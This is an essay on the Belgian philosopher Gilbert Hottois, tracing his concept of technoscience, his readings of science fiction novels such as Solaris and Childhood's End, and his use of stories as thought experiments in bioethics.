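# Gilbert Hottois on science fiction and the technological future of the human species

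## Technoscience and the place of science fiction in Hottois's early philosophy

Gilbert Hottois (1946–2019) was a Belgian philosopher who taught at the Université libre de Bruxelles and wrote about technology, bioethics and, at both ends of his career, science fiction. His lasting subject was what science and technique may eventually make of the human species. He thought that nobody could foresee the answer, and that science fiction was one of the few places where people had seriously tried to picture it. He used the word "technoscience" for modern science as an activity that transforms reality as well as describing it. He later worked in bioethics for some twenty years, and in 1981 he wrote a science fiction novel, *Species Technica*. The ideas behind both go back to the doctoral thesis he defended in 1976 and, by his own account, to the paperbacks he read as a boy.

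### The reader

That account comes from unpublished notes for an autobiography Hottois did not live to write. His colleague Jean-Noël Missa (2022) quotes the notes at length in *Éloge de Gilbert Hottois* and reports that Hottois "fell into" science fiction at the age of ten to twelve. The book that won him over was *Opération Atlantide*, a Bob Morane adventure novel, and he then read mainly novels from the French publisher Fleuve Noir. He insisted that his interest was not at all philosophical. He did not think the stories were real and had no clear idea whether what they described was possible, but he assumed that it would be someday. He also tried writing a few stories. One, which he still thought significant decades later, portrayed human beings as a sort of robot invented by extraterrestrials.

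Hottois kept reading science fiction through his first degree, in Romance languages and literature (1963–67), and largely gave it up when he turned to philosophy. By then, he says, the novels had long fed the imaginative and speculative "substrate" on which his own thinking and his criticism of other philosophers would grow. He called this quite central to the thesis.

There is some early evidence for these memories, which are easy to tidy up in old age. *Gilbert Hottois y "Species Technica"* (Missa, 2021) quotes a 1972 article in which the young Hottois, commenting on a book by his teacher Pierre Verstraeten, asked why Marxists built their whole strategy around the natural human body and never considered changing it. Missa adds that Hottois got most of his knowledge of science in those years from science fiction, popular science and futurologists such as Alvin Toffler. This helps explain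 how far ahead he was willing to look, but it also left his claims about what scientists do open to criticism.

### From language to the rebuilding of the species

The thesis has a long title beginning *Essai sur les causes, les formes, et les limites de l'inflation du langage*. Hottois published a shortened version in 1979 as *L'inflation du langage dans la philosophie contemporaine* and condensed the argument again in *Le signe et la technique* (1984), the book that made him known abroad.

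Hottois began from the observation that the leading philosophers of the 1960s and 1970s wrote mostly about language. In *L'inflation du langage et la dissociation du sens dans la philosophie contemporaine*, a 1985 lecture, Hottois (1986) observed that English-speaking philosophers had made this turn openly, while the French and Germans had resisted it and then gone further. He called the resulting condition "secondarity" because philosophers now speak second, about what others have already said. In *Gilbert Hottois, penseur de la technique*, the French philosopher Jean-Yves Goffi (1988) gives the example of a physicist who says that heat causes a metal bar to expand. The philosopher no longer proposes a truer cause and only asks what the physicist means by "cause".

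Hottois objected less to this "metalinguistic" kind, since Bertrand Russell or A. J. Ayer could still refer to things through the scientist's words. He mainly opposed the "adlinguistic" kind, which he found in Heidegger, Gadamer and Derrida. He argued in the lecture that language normally both refers to things and gives them a sense and a colouring, and that anyone who holds that being itself is language has given up reference and can only produce texts in the margins of other texts.

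Hottois explained this by arguing that scientists had taken over the access to reality that philosophers once claimed. Ancient science consisted of looking and defining, so a philosopher could feel at home in it. Modern science began with mathematics and experiment, and Hottois counted both as operations. The mathematician manipulates signs by rule without considering what they mean (Leibniz had already called such thinking "blind"), and the experimenter intervenes in what he studies. Philosophers thus lost their access to the outside world, and then found that technicians were starting to work on the human being too, which the Greeks had defined as the "living being that has speech". Hottois called the way philosophers shut all this out "foreclosure", a term from the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, and even compared their state to schizophrenia.

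This diagnosis is hard to test. A philosopher who ignores technology confirms it, and so does one who discusses technology as a part of culture, because Hottois considers that a subtler way of avoiding the subject. He also does not rule out that philosophers turned to language for reasons internal to logic. The next step in his argument, however, does not depend on the diagnosis being correct.

That step is the contrast between the symbolic and the operative. Naming a forest or holding it sacred is symbolic and leaves the trees standing, while felling it is operative. Hottois's best example is medical. A psychoanalyst treats a patient with words, assuming that the trouble itself lies in words and symbols. A doctor who uses drugs, electrodes or surgery acts directly on the brain, and what the illness means to the patient plays no part in the treatment. Goffi adds that a neurotic at least has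 a destiny, while regulating dopamine is only chemistry.

If people can work on the brain in this way, they can work on the rest of the body. Hottois listed interventions in every stage of life from conception to death, in learning, in the senses and inner experience, and in the makeup of the species. Some of them, such as test-tube babies, already existed in 1984. These interventions gave him an argument against the ordinary view that technology is a set of tools for human purposes. Judging technoscience by human needs assumes that those needs stay the same, but technoscience can change the people who have them. He therefore stopped treating human nature as fixed, and in 1984 he called humanity a *species technica*, "a plastic knot of possibilities that cannot be anticipated because they are technical".

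The human future is therefore both opaque and open. It is opaque, as Missa reconstructs the argument, because the inventions that will come directly out of present science are already hard to foresee, and later ones will rest on layers of knowledge that do not exist yet. This is why Hottois made fun of Toffler's invitation, in *Future Shock*, to take conscious charge of human evolution. To steer it, people would have to know in advance what a given trial would do to human beings, and if they knew that, they would not be inventing anything.

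The case for openness is weaker. Hottois followed Jacques Ellul, the French theorist of technology who wrote the preface to the 1984 book, in holding that technique grows without a goal. He compared its growth to biological mutation, spoke of "techno-evolution", and concluded that whatever is possible will sooner or later be done. That conclusion is itself a sweeping forecast, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the far future cannot be foreseen. He seems to have recognised the difficulty, since Missa notes that in a small book on ethics from the same year he allowed that people keep some power to slow or encourage technoscientific development.

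### The cosmic wall

In the thesis, Hottois called the limit he had reached the "cosmic wall", meaning the experience of looking towards the far future and finding no words for it. His notes say that the wall became "black transcendence" in 1984. Goffi quotes the definition, "the blind and mute begetting of the future". The future is a transcendence because it leads beyond the human altogether, and it is black because no religious or philosophical symbol sheds light on it.

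Hottois's argument relies heavily on the scale of time. *L'inflation du langage selon Gilbert Hottois* (Robert, 1982), a critical notice of the 1979 book, quotes a passage in which Hottois asks whether anyone can seriously picture a hundred million years of wars, revolutions and rising purchasing power, or a tradition ten million years old. He thought it very unlikely that humanity would keep its present form for so long. He described what might come after as "transhuman", "posthuman" and "abhuman", the last an adjective for whatever falls outside human measure and meaning without being above or below the human.

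The two books differ on what anyone should do about it. The thesis ends by suggesting that the ultimate dignity of human beings may lie in the risk of negating their own nature, though Hottois adds that he says so without exaltation. By 1984 he had become more guarded. Goffi reports that Hottois recognised surrender to black transcendence as the most radical attitude available but rejected it. He wanted to preserve ethical sensibility, by which he meant the capacity to find things right or wrong, even if that meant leaving some possibilities untried.

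### What science fiction contributed

According to Missa, the science fiction writers who mattered most in the thesis were Stanisław Lem, for *His Master's Voice* and *Summa Technologiae*, Arthur C. Clarke, for *Report on Planet Three*, and Carl Sagan, for *The Cosmic Connection*. Of these books, only *His Master's Voice* is a novel. *Summa Technologiae* is a treatise on the future of technology, Clarke's book is a collection of essays, and Sagan was an astronomer writing for the general public. Missa's explanation is that Hottois cited only what a university would accept, so the Fleuve Noir paperbacks do not appear in the notes. This is plausible, but it means that the evidence for a debt to fiction proper is largely Hottois's own later testimony, and a reader could have picked up the same sense of cosmic time from Sagan alone.

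The imagination nevertheless has a specific role in the argument. Hottois's main hypothesis was that neither mathematics nor technique belongs to language. He admitted supporting it less with reasons than with "testimonies", and his own position left him little choice, because if language cannot grasp the operative, philosophers cannot reach it by reasoning. So in the last part of the thesis, printed in the 1979 book as "Philosophie et futur", he turned to what he called the new imaginary, the stock of images in which his contemporaries pictured technoscience. According to Robert, this imaginary feeds technoscientific utopias, science fiction and futurology. Hottois expected this part of the thesis to revolt his readers, and it was the part he cared about most. He also hoped that a new imaginary might counterbalance the wish to keep humanity as it is.

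Hottois first used the word "techno-science" in his thesis, in a sentence that Missa quotes. He proposes there that techno-science is what contemporary philosophers have foreclosed, and goes on to mention "the cosmos with its transhuman possibilities". From the start, Hottois used the term for something that might put an end to human beings as they are. Many later writers have instead used it for the ties between laboratories, money and the state.

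### Who coined the word

Hottois believed that he had coined the term "technoscience". In a late chapter, *Technoscience*, he refers to the period when he "first thought it up". He is a little more careful in his encyclopedia entry, also called *Technoscience*, where he says that the term dates from the 1970s and first appeared in an important way in the title of his 1978 article, "Ethique et techno-science". He also names the French philosopher Gaston Bachelard as a forerunner, for writing of "science technique" in 1934. Missa dates the term's first use in Hottois's writings to the thesis.

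The fullest treatment, Hottois's (2014) *Généalogies philosophique, politique et imaginaire de la technoscience*, gives technoscience two origins. The first is in political science, where he discusses "technoscience agencies" and a "technoscience presidency", leaving both terms in English. He calls the second philosophical and science-fictional, and in it he contrasts the outdated image of science he had found among philosophers with a forward-looking one inspired by science fiction. The separate political origin makes it hard to credit the word to a single inventor. It is safer to say that Hottois arrived at it independently and was among the first to give it philosophical weight. This is consistent with Bensaude-Vincent and Loeve (2018), who date the word's philosophical significance to the 1970s in *Toward a Philosophy of Technosciences* without naming an author.

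In the 1980s, Jean-François Lyotard and Bruno Latour spread the word "technoscience" with meanings different from Hottois's. Bensaude-Vincent and Loeve cite a count in which nearly 42 per cent of the citations using the word refer to one book by the American scholar Donna Haraway.

### Does the opposition of sign and technique hold?

Goffi admired Hottois and says he criticises him almost with regret, but he rejects a central part of the argument. Hottois refused to leave theory to the scientist and operation to the engineer, as a more cautious version of the argument would. He said that pure research is mathematical and that mathematics is itself the manipulation of blind signs, so no science is purely theoretical. Goffi identifies this as instrumentalism, the familiar and contested doctrine that a physical theory is only a formal device for predicting the results of experiments. He objects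 that explanation and prediction can be separate, as they are in Darwin's theory of evolution, and realists such as Karl Popper and Mario Bunge hold that theories are about something real. Besides, if a theory were nothing but formalism, nobody could popularise it. This last point is perhaps stronger than Goffi knew, since Hottois had learned much of his science from popularisers. Goffi concludes that if theory differs from technique even in principle, then strictly speaking there is no "techno-science".

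Strictly speaking he seems right, but the word can still be used in a looser sense. In the encyclopedia entry, Hottois defines technoscience by the strong interactions between science and technology in research, and gives the example of a mouse that biologists have altered so that it develops cancer. The mouse is a living animal, a model for research and a patented invention, and it can be all three without theory being an illusion.

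Robert raised a different difficulty, that anyone who discusses the operative, Hottois included, has to do so in language. He also thought it too easy to declare that mathematics is not a language. Hottois himself described mathematics as a manipulation of signs through which people transform things. If so, some signs operate, and he can separate the symbolic from the operative only by denying that these signs are language. Computing also complicates the distinction. In the 1985 lecture, Hottois described the gradual transfer of the whole symbolic order into the memories of connected computers, where a text is also data for a machine to process.

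Hottois himself later moved away from parts of his early position. In a lecture on attitudes to technology (*La technoscience*), he faults the philosopher Gilbert Simondon for equating culture with language while overlooking that language is itself material, invented and artificial. The same criticism applies to Hottois's own position in 1976. In a postface to the reissue of his 1984 book, *Le signe et la technique*, Hottois (2018) distances himself from its "essentialist and literary" style but stands by its questions and criticisms.

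A more modest contrast remains, between changing people through what they understand and changing them in ways that bypass their understanding. It is enough to support the claim that technicians may one day rebuild the species. The future is opaque regardless of any such contrast, because nobody can know the results of research before doing it. The stronger thesis, that language can never give an adequate account of technique, has to go. Hottois had good reason to abandon it, because novels are made of language too, and on the strict view of 1976 Lem would be no better placed than Heidegger to say anything about the far future.

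## How fiction opens a future that cannot be predicted

Nine years after the thesis, Hottois wrote at length about the novels themselves in *Science-fiction et fiction spéculative* (1985), a collection of essays that he edited. He defended a genre that literary critics, especially French-speaking ones, kept in what he called a ghetto. He thought science fiction offended them because its writers were fascinated by science and machines. Bad writing did not explain their contempt, in his view, since most respectable literature is mediocre too. He answered the charge of escapism by saying that the real escapists were serious novelists whose characters go on loving, suffering and dying as people did five hundred years ago.

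### Playing with possibilities

In the foreword, Hottois describes the genre as a mixture of science, fiction and speculation, and notes that the S in "SF" can stand for either science or speculation. He complains that readers tend to focus on one of the three and ignore the others. Some see only the fiction and classify the books as fantasy. Others want a novelist only to develop a scientific hypothesis. Even those who enjoy the speculation may forget that it concerns a world shaped by technoscience, which Hottois thinks makes it original and difficult. He thinks critics have neglected speculation most, and is pleased that American philosophers take it seriously. A journal on philosophy and science fiction had existed in the United States since 1981, and Robert Nozick of Harvard was among the professors involved.

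Hottois's main argument is that nobody can foresee the far future, so its possibilities are unlimited. Science fiction writers play with these possibilities, and he sees their games as attempts "to tame, to humanise, perhaps to exorcise" what is abhuman in technoscience. Some of the games concern daily life in a mining colony near Jupiter, for example, or in a family that reproduces by cloning. Others concern the fate of the whole species, and these interested him more.

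The first step concludes too much, because ignorance of the future does not make everything possible. Someone who cannot predict the roll of a die still knows that it will not come up seven. But ignorance does make it hard for people to say which possibilities are closed. That is enough to justify the games, though it gives no reason to believe that any particular novel describes something that could happen.

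### Contact in Lem and Hoyle

In his own essay for the collection, Hottois arranged novels by how far the beings in them differ from humans, using language as the test. Human speech depends on air and on a particular throat, ear and brain, so it may mean nothing away from the Earth, even though philosophers had long treated it as the mark of a universal reason.

He found the problem in real science too. The Pioneer 10 space probe left in 1972 with an engraved plaque for anyone who found it. Its designers showed the Sun's position using fourteen pulsars and a unit of measurement based on the hydrogen atom. They expected any civilisation with comparable physics to work this out. They also included a drawing of a naked man and woman. Hottois thought the drawing would be as unreadable as a written sentence, because aliens would need something like human bodies and human drawing conventions to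 recognise it.

Stanisław Lem takes this much further in *Solaris* (1961). The planet Solaris has an ocean that seems to be alive and can influence the planet's orbit. Scientists have filled a library with theories about it but cannot agree whether it is a primitive organism, a gigantic brain or some sort of machine.

The scientists first try to reach the Ocean by lowering transmitters and receivers into it and building special computers to analyse the results. The electrical discharges have a kind of mathematical order, and some researchers conclude that they are overhearing scraps of an endless monologue beyond human understanding. Most of their colleagues reject this, and soon the specialists no longer understand one another either. Other scientists study the enormous shapes that rise from the surface. The "mimoids" copy nearby objects and at first seem to offer a view into the Ocean,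 while the "symmetriads" resemble equations unfolding in space and time. These studies lead to no exchange with the Ocean.

The last contact comes from the Ocean itself. Each person on the research station meets a living figure drawn from his own memories or fantasies. Kelvin, the main character, wakes beside Harey, whose suicide he had more or less knowingly helped cause. Her wounds heal within minutes, and when he sends her into space, an identical visitor takes her place.

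Like Lem's characters, Hottois rejects as ridiculously human the idea that the Ocean is punishing the guilty. He takes from the novel a possible explanation of how the visitors arise, though not why. The Ocean may detect only the physical structure of brains. On this account, it finds the deepest trace in a person's memory and builds what the trace encodes, much as someone might follow a recipe without knowing what the dish is for. It would not perceive bodies, persons or the words they exchange. A better dictionary would therefore not help the scientists communicate with the Ocean, because it would have no notion of anyone it could talk to.

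The Ocean acts on Kelvin's brain without regard to meaning, roughly as the doctor in Hottois's earlier example does when treating a patient with drugs and electrodes. Lem's story is also more complex than the contrast it seems to illustrate between the operative and the symbolic. The visitor is terrible to Kelvin because of what Harey meant to him, so a purely physical operation has its full effect only through a meaning that the Ocean cannot perceive.

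In *Solaris*, one of Lem's characters says that people who claim to seek other worlds only want mirrors. Hottois concludes that these people have too banal an idea of themselves as well. In his reading, a human being is as odd an object in the cosmos as the Ocean, and the novel does not express contempt for humanity.

Lem's *His Master's Voice* (1968), which Hottois had already used in the thesis, connects alien contact to the future. American scientists try to decode a stream of particles that appears to be a message from space. The narrator remarks that a telegram announcing a grandmother's death and a funeral on Wednesday could be translated into any human language, but would mean nothing to creatures that reproduce by splitting like amoebas. Hottois also argues that a civilisation may understand an earlier one but cannot understand one thousands or millions of years ahead of it, and might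 not even notice it. The scientists are therefore in the position of anyone trying to imagine humanity's distant descendants. They use a fraction of the message to make a strange substance that gets its energy from nuclear reactions inside itself, but never learn what the substance is for.

In *A for Andromeda*, by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the television writer John Elliot, scientists using a radio telescope pick up a message containing the plans for an immensely powerful computer. They build the computer and use it to produce an artificial woman who can connect her brain directly to it. Some of the team begin to suspect that they are serving the machine, and through it the unknown purposes of beings in another galaxy. Living beings normally make machines to use, and Hottois singles out the story's reversal of this, in which a machine has a living being made for its own use. He is less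 impressed by the ending, in which the hero and the artificial woman destroy the computer, and calls it good cosmic melodrama.

### Two futures in Clarke

Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* is about what humans themselves may become. Alien ships hover over the world's cities for more than a century, and their occupants, the Overlords, keep humanity from destroying itself. People learn the purpose of this guardianship only at the end. Humans are about to develop psychic powers, merge into a single mind and vanish into a still larger one, the Overmind. The Overlords have kept their individuality and far surpass humans in intelligence and technology, but they cannot follow because their evolution has come to a dead end. The last man, Jan, sees that one road leads to the Overlords and the other to the Overmind, and that neither has anything to do with what people had hoped for or feared.

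Hottois admired how Clarke makes such a change stranger than death. The species continues when people die, but in Clarke's story nothing human continues, even though the children survive in some form.

*Childhood's End* fits poorly with Hottois's own principles, however. Elsewhere in the essay he quotes a passage from Clarke's *2001* in which biologists speculate that advanced beings will replace their bodies with machines and may go further still. He objects that minds without any natural form belong to religion, and that a writer who imagines the future has to know where to stop and admit that it is opaque. He criticizes the cosmic endings of the philosopher and novelist Olaf Stapledon for the same reason. By that standard he should also object to the Overmind, but he only warns readers against hastily taking it for another version of God. Nor does he discuss the fact that the technically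 advanced Overlords are the ones who cannot evolve further, although he thought technique opened the human future.

Hottois found a fully technical future in *The City and the Stars*, which Clarke finished in 1955. The novel is set partly in Diaspar, a sealed city run by a central computer. The city's floors show no wear after millions of years, because the computer stores a description of every atom in the city and continually produces the city from it. To demolish a building, the inhabitants have to change the stored description.

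The people come from the same memory banks. They enter the world physically adult, live for about a thousand years, choose which memories to keep and then go back into storage. Much later they return in new bodies and gradually regain their old memories. Only about one citizen in a hundred is alive at any time, and because the time between lives varies, the same population never appears twice. This gives Clarke's characters something like immortality without complete repetition.

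Hottois calls this an "informatic ontology", meaning that in Diaspar to exist is to be on record. In his example, Alvin, the young hero, has looked through a stone grille at the edge of the city and seen a desert. When Alvin finds the same grille in the computer's model of Diaspar and looks out, he sees nothing, because the desert is not part of the city and the computer has no record of it. Diaspar's citizens learn to believe that nothing lies outside, and the thought of leaving horrifies them.

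In a note, Hottois refers the reader to *L'inflation du langage*, his 1979 book, which accused philosophers of "foreclosure" of the world outside language. Diaspar is a city engineered to shut out the outside world in the same way. This complicates his picture of technoscience as the force that breaks through closed systems of signs. It also shows how the future could stop being opaque, since people with complete technical control over their world might use it to prevent anything new. Outside the city, the novel includes Lys, a country of telepaths who live close to nature and are still mortal, but Hottois only mentions it briefly because the city interested him more.

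### The poor alien

These books were exceptions. Hottois complains that anyone who reads widely in science fiction is usually disappointed by how banal its other worlds are. Many writers ignore the problem of language and let aliens or people of the far future talk as we do. Those who notice the problem often settle for an easy solution, such as a translating machine or aliens who have learned American English from radio and television.

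Science fiction's favourite solution to the problem of communicating with aliens is telepathy, which Hottois objected to on philosophical grounds. A telepath from another planet can read a human mind only if there is pure thought underneath all languages, the same for everyone and independent of matter. Hottois held that thought depends on language, and language on a particular form of life. He therefore saw telepathy as an ancient belief in pure spirit that didn't belong in a universe supposedly governed by physics. He made an exception for stories that explain it physically. In Hoyle's *The Black Cloud*, a living cloud of interstellar gas thinks using radio waves, and the characters wonder whether beings who share every thought at once would still be separate individuals.

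The complaint narrows his claim. If most science fiction writers cannot imagine anything really different, the genre as a whole does not open the future, and the argument depends on a few books by Lem, Clarke, Hoyle and one or two others. Hottois would probably have accepted this, since we don't judge the novel as a form by its average example either.

A more serious problem is that he gives the genre two conflicting tasks. According to the foreword, the stories tame the abhuman. In the essay, he says that science fiction has an "apocalyptic vocation", meaning that its deepest aim is to cultivate abhuman possibilities. By the foreword's standard, the poor books do their job very well, because an alien who speaks American English has been thoroughly tamed. But his literary judgments all follow the essay's standard. He would do better to drop the claim about taming, or to say that taming explains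 why people like science fiction and that the best books resist it.

Hottois may also have learned nothing from the novels and simply chosen those that fit his views. He already believed that language stops at the edge of the human world, and he ranked the books by how well their authors understood this. But *Solaris* does add something to the "cosmic wall" of the thesis. The wall was a general claim that language fails, while Lem shows scientists trying one reasonable method after another and discovering which human assumption each depended on. Readers finish the book without knowing what the Ocean is, but with a better idea of how they had been picturing it. This negative result seems to be the best-supported part of Hottois's case.

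A novel can use a stock device and still be good. In Ian Watson's *The Embedding* (1973), the novel Hottois ranks highest on the subject of language, aliens have learned human speech from radio broadcasts, which he admits is one of the most banal solutions available. The aliens then offer technical knowledge in exchange for six living human brains, each competent in a different language, because they hope to get beyond reality by comparing all the languages in the galaxy.

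### Exploring without predicting

Science fiction can open up the future without forecasting it correctly. Hottois (2010) illustrates this in *De l’intérêt de la sf pour les débats autour des technosciences* with an example from Isaac Asimov, who described three ways an author in 1880 could have written about the motor car. One author tells how an inventor overcomes the technical obstacles. Another adds rivals who try to steal or sabotage the machine. A third starts with a society that already has cars, and has to imagine the oil industry, the spreading cities, the accidents and the congestion. Traffic jams were very hard to foresee in 1880, even though the car itself was easy to predict.

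Hottois replies that such stories are meant to explore. He values having many different stories about the same invention, because each person tends to judge it from a narrow set of assumptions. This standard is sensible, and it means that a single mistaken story does no harm. But a hundred stories can all miss the same thing, and if no writer in 1880 thought of the traffic jam, more writers of the same kind would not have helped.

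The lecture also shows that the dispute about prediction is older than the name "science fiction". In 1909 the French novelist Maurice Renard called Jules Verne timid for writing about machines that were almost ready, such as the submarine. He preferred H. G. Wells, whose time machine took science into the unknown. Hottois shared this preference for speculation over gadgets.

In *Généalogies philosophique, politique et imaginaire de la technoscience*, he asks directly whether science fiction sheds light on the future, and distinguishes five conceptions of the relation between them:

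- anticipating the future;
- making people aware of the future as a dimension;
- keeping an independent watch on what may be coming;
- educating people for change;
- opening minds to what is possible.

Only anticipation can be checked against later events. Awareness, education and openness concern a novel's effects on readers, so a novel could achieve all three even if everything it describes is wrong. "Opening to possibilities" is the closest to what Hottois had argued in 1985. The weakness of these three conceptions is that they require evidence about readers, which close readings of novels cannot supply.

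Some people who study the future professionally have taken an interest in science fiction. *La prospective est-elle de la science-fiction ?*, a note from IWEPS, Wallonia's public institute for foresight and statistics, points out that foresight and science fiction both rely on imagination and look far ahead, and that practitioners of both often want to change people's attitude to the future. The French foresight journal *Futuribles* began a series on science fiction in 2016, for which Hottois (2017) wrote about trans/posthumanism in recent novels. This interest does not show that reading science fiction improves forecasts.

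### Is science fiction only about the present?

Many critics would say that this discussion starts from a mistake, because science fiction uses an imaginary future to criticise the society in which it is written. Marc Atallah, for example, calls science fiction "fundamentally a critical art" in the title of an article for *La science-fiction et l’enseignement du politique*, a journal issue on science fiction and the teaching of politics. This view has considerable merit, because novelists have only present knowledge to work with and write for present readers, who have to care about the characters.

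Hottois himself supplies some evidence that science fiction reflects its own time. He described *A for Andromeda* as governed throughout by the cybernetic mythology of its time, and in the 2010 lecture he recommended science fiction as material for studying how people in a given period saw science and technology. He called the genre a "truly contemporary" literature in the title of his 1985 foreword, and the same collection includes Christian Delcourt's essay "A future fascinated by the present".

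In *Généalogies* he answers that the critical view rests on debatable presuppositions. His objections concern a certain vision of technoscience, the way contemporary society receives technoscience, and the need to put the critical view itself into historical perspective. He then turns to the early science fiction he calls "prophetic". The history he gives in the lecture supports him, since Hugo Gernsback's readers were not mainly criticising the present. Gernsback, the editor who established the term "science fiction" in 1929, had founded his first magazine in the field for amateur inventors. He warned them that it was unwise to call anything impossible, and encouraged them to think that they were helping civilisation forward.

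Hottois's definition of the genre, however, favours his argument. In the 1985 essay he classes Orwell's *1984* as "political fiction", because its rulers use technology for familiar human purposes such as power, and nothing in the book threatens the human form. The distinction is reasonable, but it excludes by definition one of the best examples of the critical view.

Hottois can still deny that science fiction is *only* about the present. Diaspar clearly comes from the early years of computing, but Clarke could still use it to suggest that a person might be a pattern that a machine could store and restore, an idea few of his readers would have had before. Hottois notes that Clarke raised a doubt about this in one of his non-fiction books. If quantum physics limits how exactly anything can be described at the smallest scale, the copy would only ever be approximately the same person.

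## Stories as thought experiments in philosophy and bioethics

From the mid-1980s Hottois worked mainly on bioethics. When he returned to science fiction, he now argued that novels could help the people who have to judge new techniques. He thought these people already reason from imagined futures and usually do it badly.

### An unlikely bioethicist

Hottois's own theory gave him little reason to enter bioethics. In *Le signe et la technique* he had argued that moral categories belong to the human form of life, so nobody can use them to judge a change that would lead beyond it. Missa traces his move into the field to a national bioethics conference that Wivina Demeester, the Belgian secretary of state for public health, was planning for 1987. She wanted all the country's ideological camps to take part, but only the Catholic universities had done much work on the subject. She needed a secular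 philosopher, and Hottois accepted the role. He helped found a bioethics research centre in 1986, sat on Belgium's national bioethics committee from 1996 to 2010, and belonged to the group that advises the European Commission on the ethics of science and new technologies.

Missa explains the change with two questions Hottois asked in 1984. In *Le signe et la technique* he asked what would become of human beings in a million years. In a smaller book from the same year he asked what we are going to make of them, which we have to answer now. Hottois accepted that technoscience would change people, and wanted them to negotiate the changes to cause the least suffering and leave the most room to flourish. He preferred pragmatic consensus, worked out in independent committees whose members came from different disciplines and held different convictions.

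In his autobiographical notes he traces this liberal attitude to science fiction, along with "a certain intellectual and ethical anarchism". Combining anarchism with committee work makes some sense, because someone who thinks that no authority knows what human beings ought to become has good reason to want many parties involved in the discussion.

Hottois returned to science fiction around 2000, two years before he published his own novel. Hottois (2000) edited *Philosophie et science-fiction*, a 156-page volume in the annals of his university's philosophy institute. The publisher's description lists questions that the contributors were to draw on, including whether philosophers' existing concepts can make sense of the hybrid notion of "science fiction", whether the genre continues the tradition of utopias, and how its images relate to those of myth and religion. Another question, which could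 have come from his thesis, is whether philosophers resist science fiction in some particular way and whether anyone can explain why. The Belgian philosopher of science Isabelle Stengers contributed an essay called *Science-fiction et expérimentation*.

### Scenarios nobody admits to

Hottois made the practical argument most fully in a lecture in Montpellier in 2010. He begins with the thought experiment, an imagined case that someone works through to see what follows or to test a belief. Philosophers have always used such cases, from Achilles and the tortoise to Descartes's evil genius, and some recent ones are plainly science fiction. Hilary Putnam imagined a brain in a vat. Derek Parfit imagined a machine that destroys a traveller and builds an exact replica elsewhere, and asked whether the traveller survives.

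In Hottois's view, philosophers and novelists treat possibilities differently. A philosopher often considers them only to narrow them down, hoping to find what could not have been otherwise. Science fiction writers seem to assume that every limit could have been otherwise, which does not mean that there are no limits. Descombes (2022), in *De l'avantage (ou non) de définir la science-fiction (comme expérience de pensée)*, goes further and uses the thought experiment to propose a new definition of the genre. Hottois's argument does not need a definition, because one story can serve as a thought experiment whether or not all the others do.

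He then turns to bioethics, where people constantly imagine what would happen if parents could choose a child's sex, or if healthy people could buy implants. They rarely call these scenarios thought experiments, and the scenarios are often crude and one-sided, as Hottois had seen at first hand. Since the late 1990s the European Union has required an ethical review of research projects that apply for its funding. The review is meant to cover the researchers' methods, their aims, and the unintended uses and consequences that might follow. The last of these caused a good deal of argument during the drafting of a 1997 opinion for the Commission.

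Reviewers can check a protocol and read a statement of aims, but they have to imagine the unintended consequences, like the third author in Asimov's example, who in 1880 had to imagine a society already full of cars. Hottois noticed that scientists' rhetoric was also full of imagined futures and of invented examples that had become models for everything else. He gives this as one of his reasons for returning to science fiction.

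Philosophers also think through examples. Hottois points out that Heidegger thought about technique first through a hammer, a nail and a board, later through a hydroelectric plant, and finally through cybernetics. A philosopher who starts with the hammer will probably reach a different view of technique from one who starts with the power station. Hottois had already written about this in "Science-fiction et diète de l'imagination philosophique", his contribution to Missa's collection on human enhancement, « Enhancement » (2009). The "diet" is probably an allusion to Wittgenstein, who blamed philosophical illness on feeding one's thinking with only one kind of example.

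An obvious objection to using stories as thought experiments is that philosophers deliberately keep their examples simple. In Putnam's "Twin Earth" case, a planet is just like ours except that the liquid people there call water has a different chemical makeup, so readers know exactly what they are reacting to. A novelist changes many things at once and adds a sympathetic narrator, so a committee member who finds the novel disturbing may not be able to say what disturbed them.

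This seems right about weighing consequences, since a novel gives no probabilities and a vivid scenario may well seem more likely than it is. But it seems wrong about finding them, because a committee has to think of a consequence, such as the traffic jams that cars cause, before it can weigh it, and a case reduced to a single variable is little help with that. Hottois's conclusion therefore holds if "improves the debate" means that the participants overlook less.

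### What the stories are for

Hottois complains that philosophers who cite science fiction tend to know only *Frankenstein*, Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* and Orwell's *1984*. He looks at what four thinkers wanted from the genre.

The German philosopher Hans Jonas wanted science fiction to frighten people in a disciplined way. His "heuristic of fear" holds that people find out what they value by imagining its loss. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* he says that the serious side of science fiction lies in well-informed thought experiments of this kind, and he cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as an example. The American political theorist Francis Fukuyama relied on the same novel even more heavily. Early in *Our Posthuman Future* he writes: "The aim of this book is to argue that Huxley was right". He compares the antidepressant Prozac to soma, the drug that keeps Huxley's characters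 content.

The American bioethicist H. Tristram Engelhardt drew nearly the opposite lesson from Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), which follows humanity through a long succession of new species, many of them made on purpose. Engelhardt concluded that nothing about human nature is sacrosanct in general secular terms, and that people are therefore morally free, from a secular point of view, to reshape it, provided they act prudently and benevolently and their collaborators consent.

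Hottois clearly prefers Engelhardt, and thinks Engelhardt's vision is generous partly because he read more widely, since he also cites Clarke and Kurt Vonnegut. Hottois may be right about that, but Stapledon's novel does not establish either lesson. A reader who believes that human nature is sacred can finish it and conclude that its eighteen human species repeatedly committed sacrilege. Engelhardt's argument depends on the words "secular terms", which come from him and not from the novel. The condition about consent is also harder to meet than it looks, because the people a redesign would affect most have not been born.

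Jonas and Engelhardt disagree about what to do under uncertainty, not really about fiction, which can offer both warnings and invitations. Jonas holds that when the stakes are high enough, the bad forecast should count for more than the good one. Fiction cannot settle whether he is right. The critical study *Gilbert Hottois et l'ontologie humaine* is close to Jonas here. It describes trans/posthumanism as an absolute danger and calls for political regulation to preserve the "idea of man".

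Jürgen Habermas objected to science fiction as a genre because he thought it feeds speculation that blurs essential boundaries between human, animal and machine, and between the natural and the artificial. He found Huxley's *Brave New World* unhelpful because it is about a totalitarian state that breeds its citizens, while he feared a liberal eugenics in which parents choose for themselves.

Hottois replies that this is the central point, since the name "science fiction" itself joins two things that people used to keep apart. He adds that the blurring is already happening in laboratories. Researchers who work with atoms and molecules find no line between living and inert matter at that scale, and engineers can turn anything a person sees or hears into digital data. He suggests that Habermas would rather not face this blurring constructively.

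This is an incomplete answer to Habermas, because a boundary can matter morally without showing up at the scale of atoms. Habermas worried that people whose parents had designed them might not feel they had authored their own lives, and facts about molecules are irrelevant to that worry. Hottois would do better to argue that anyone who considers a distinction essential should want to test it on cases where it is hard to maintain, and that novelists supply those cases.

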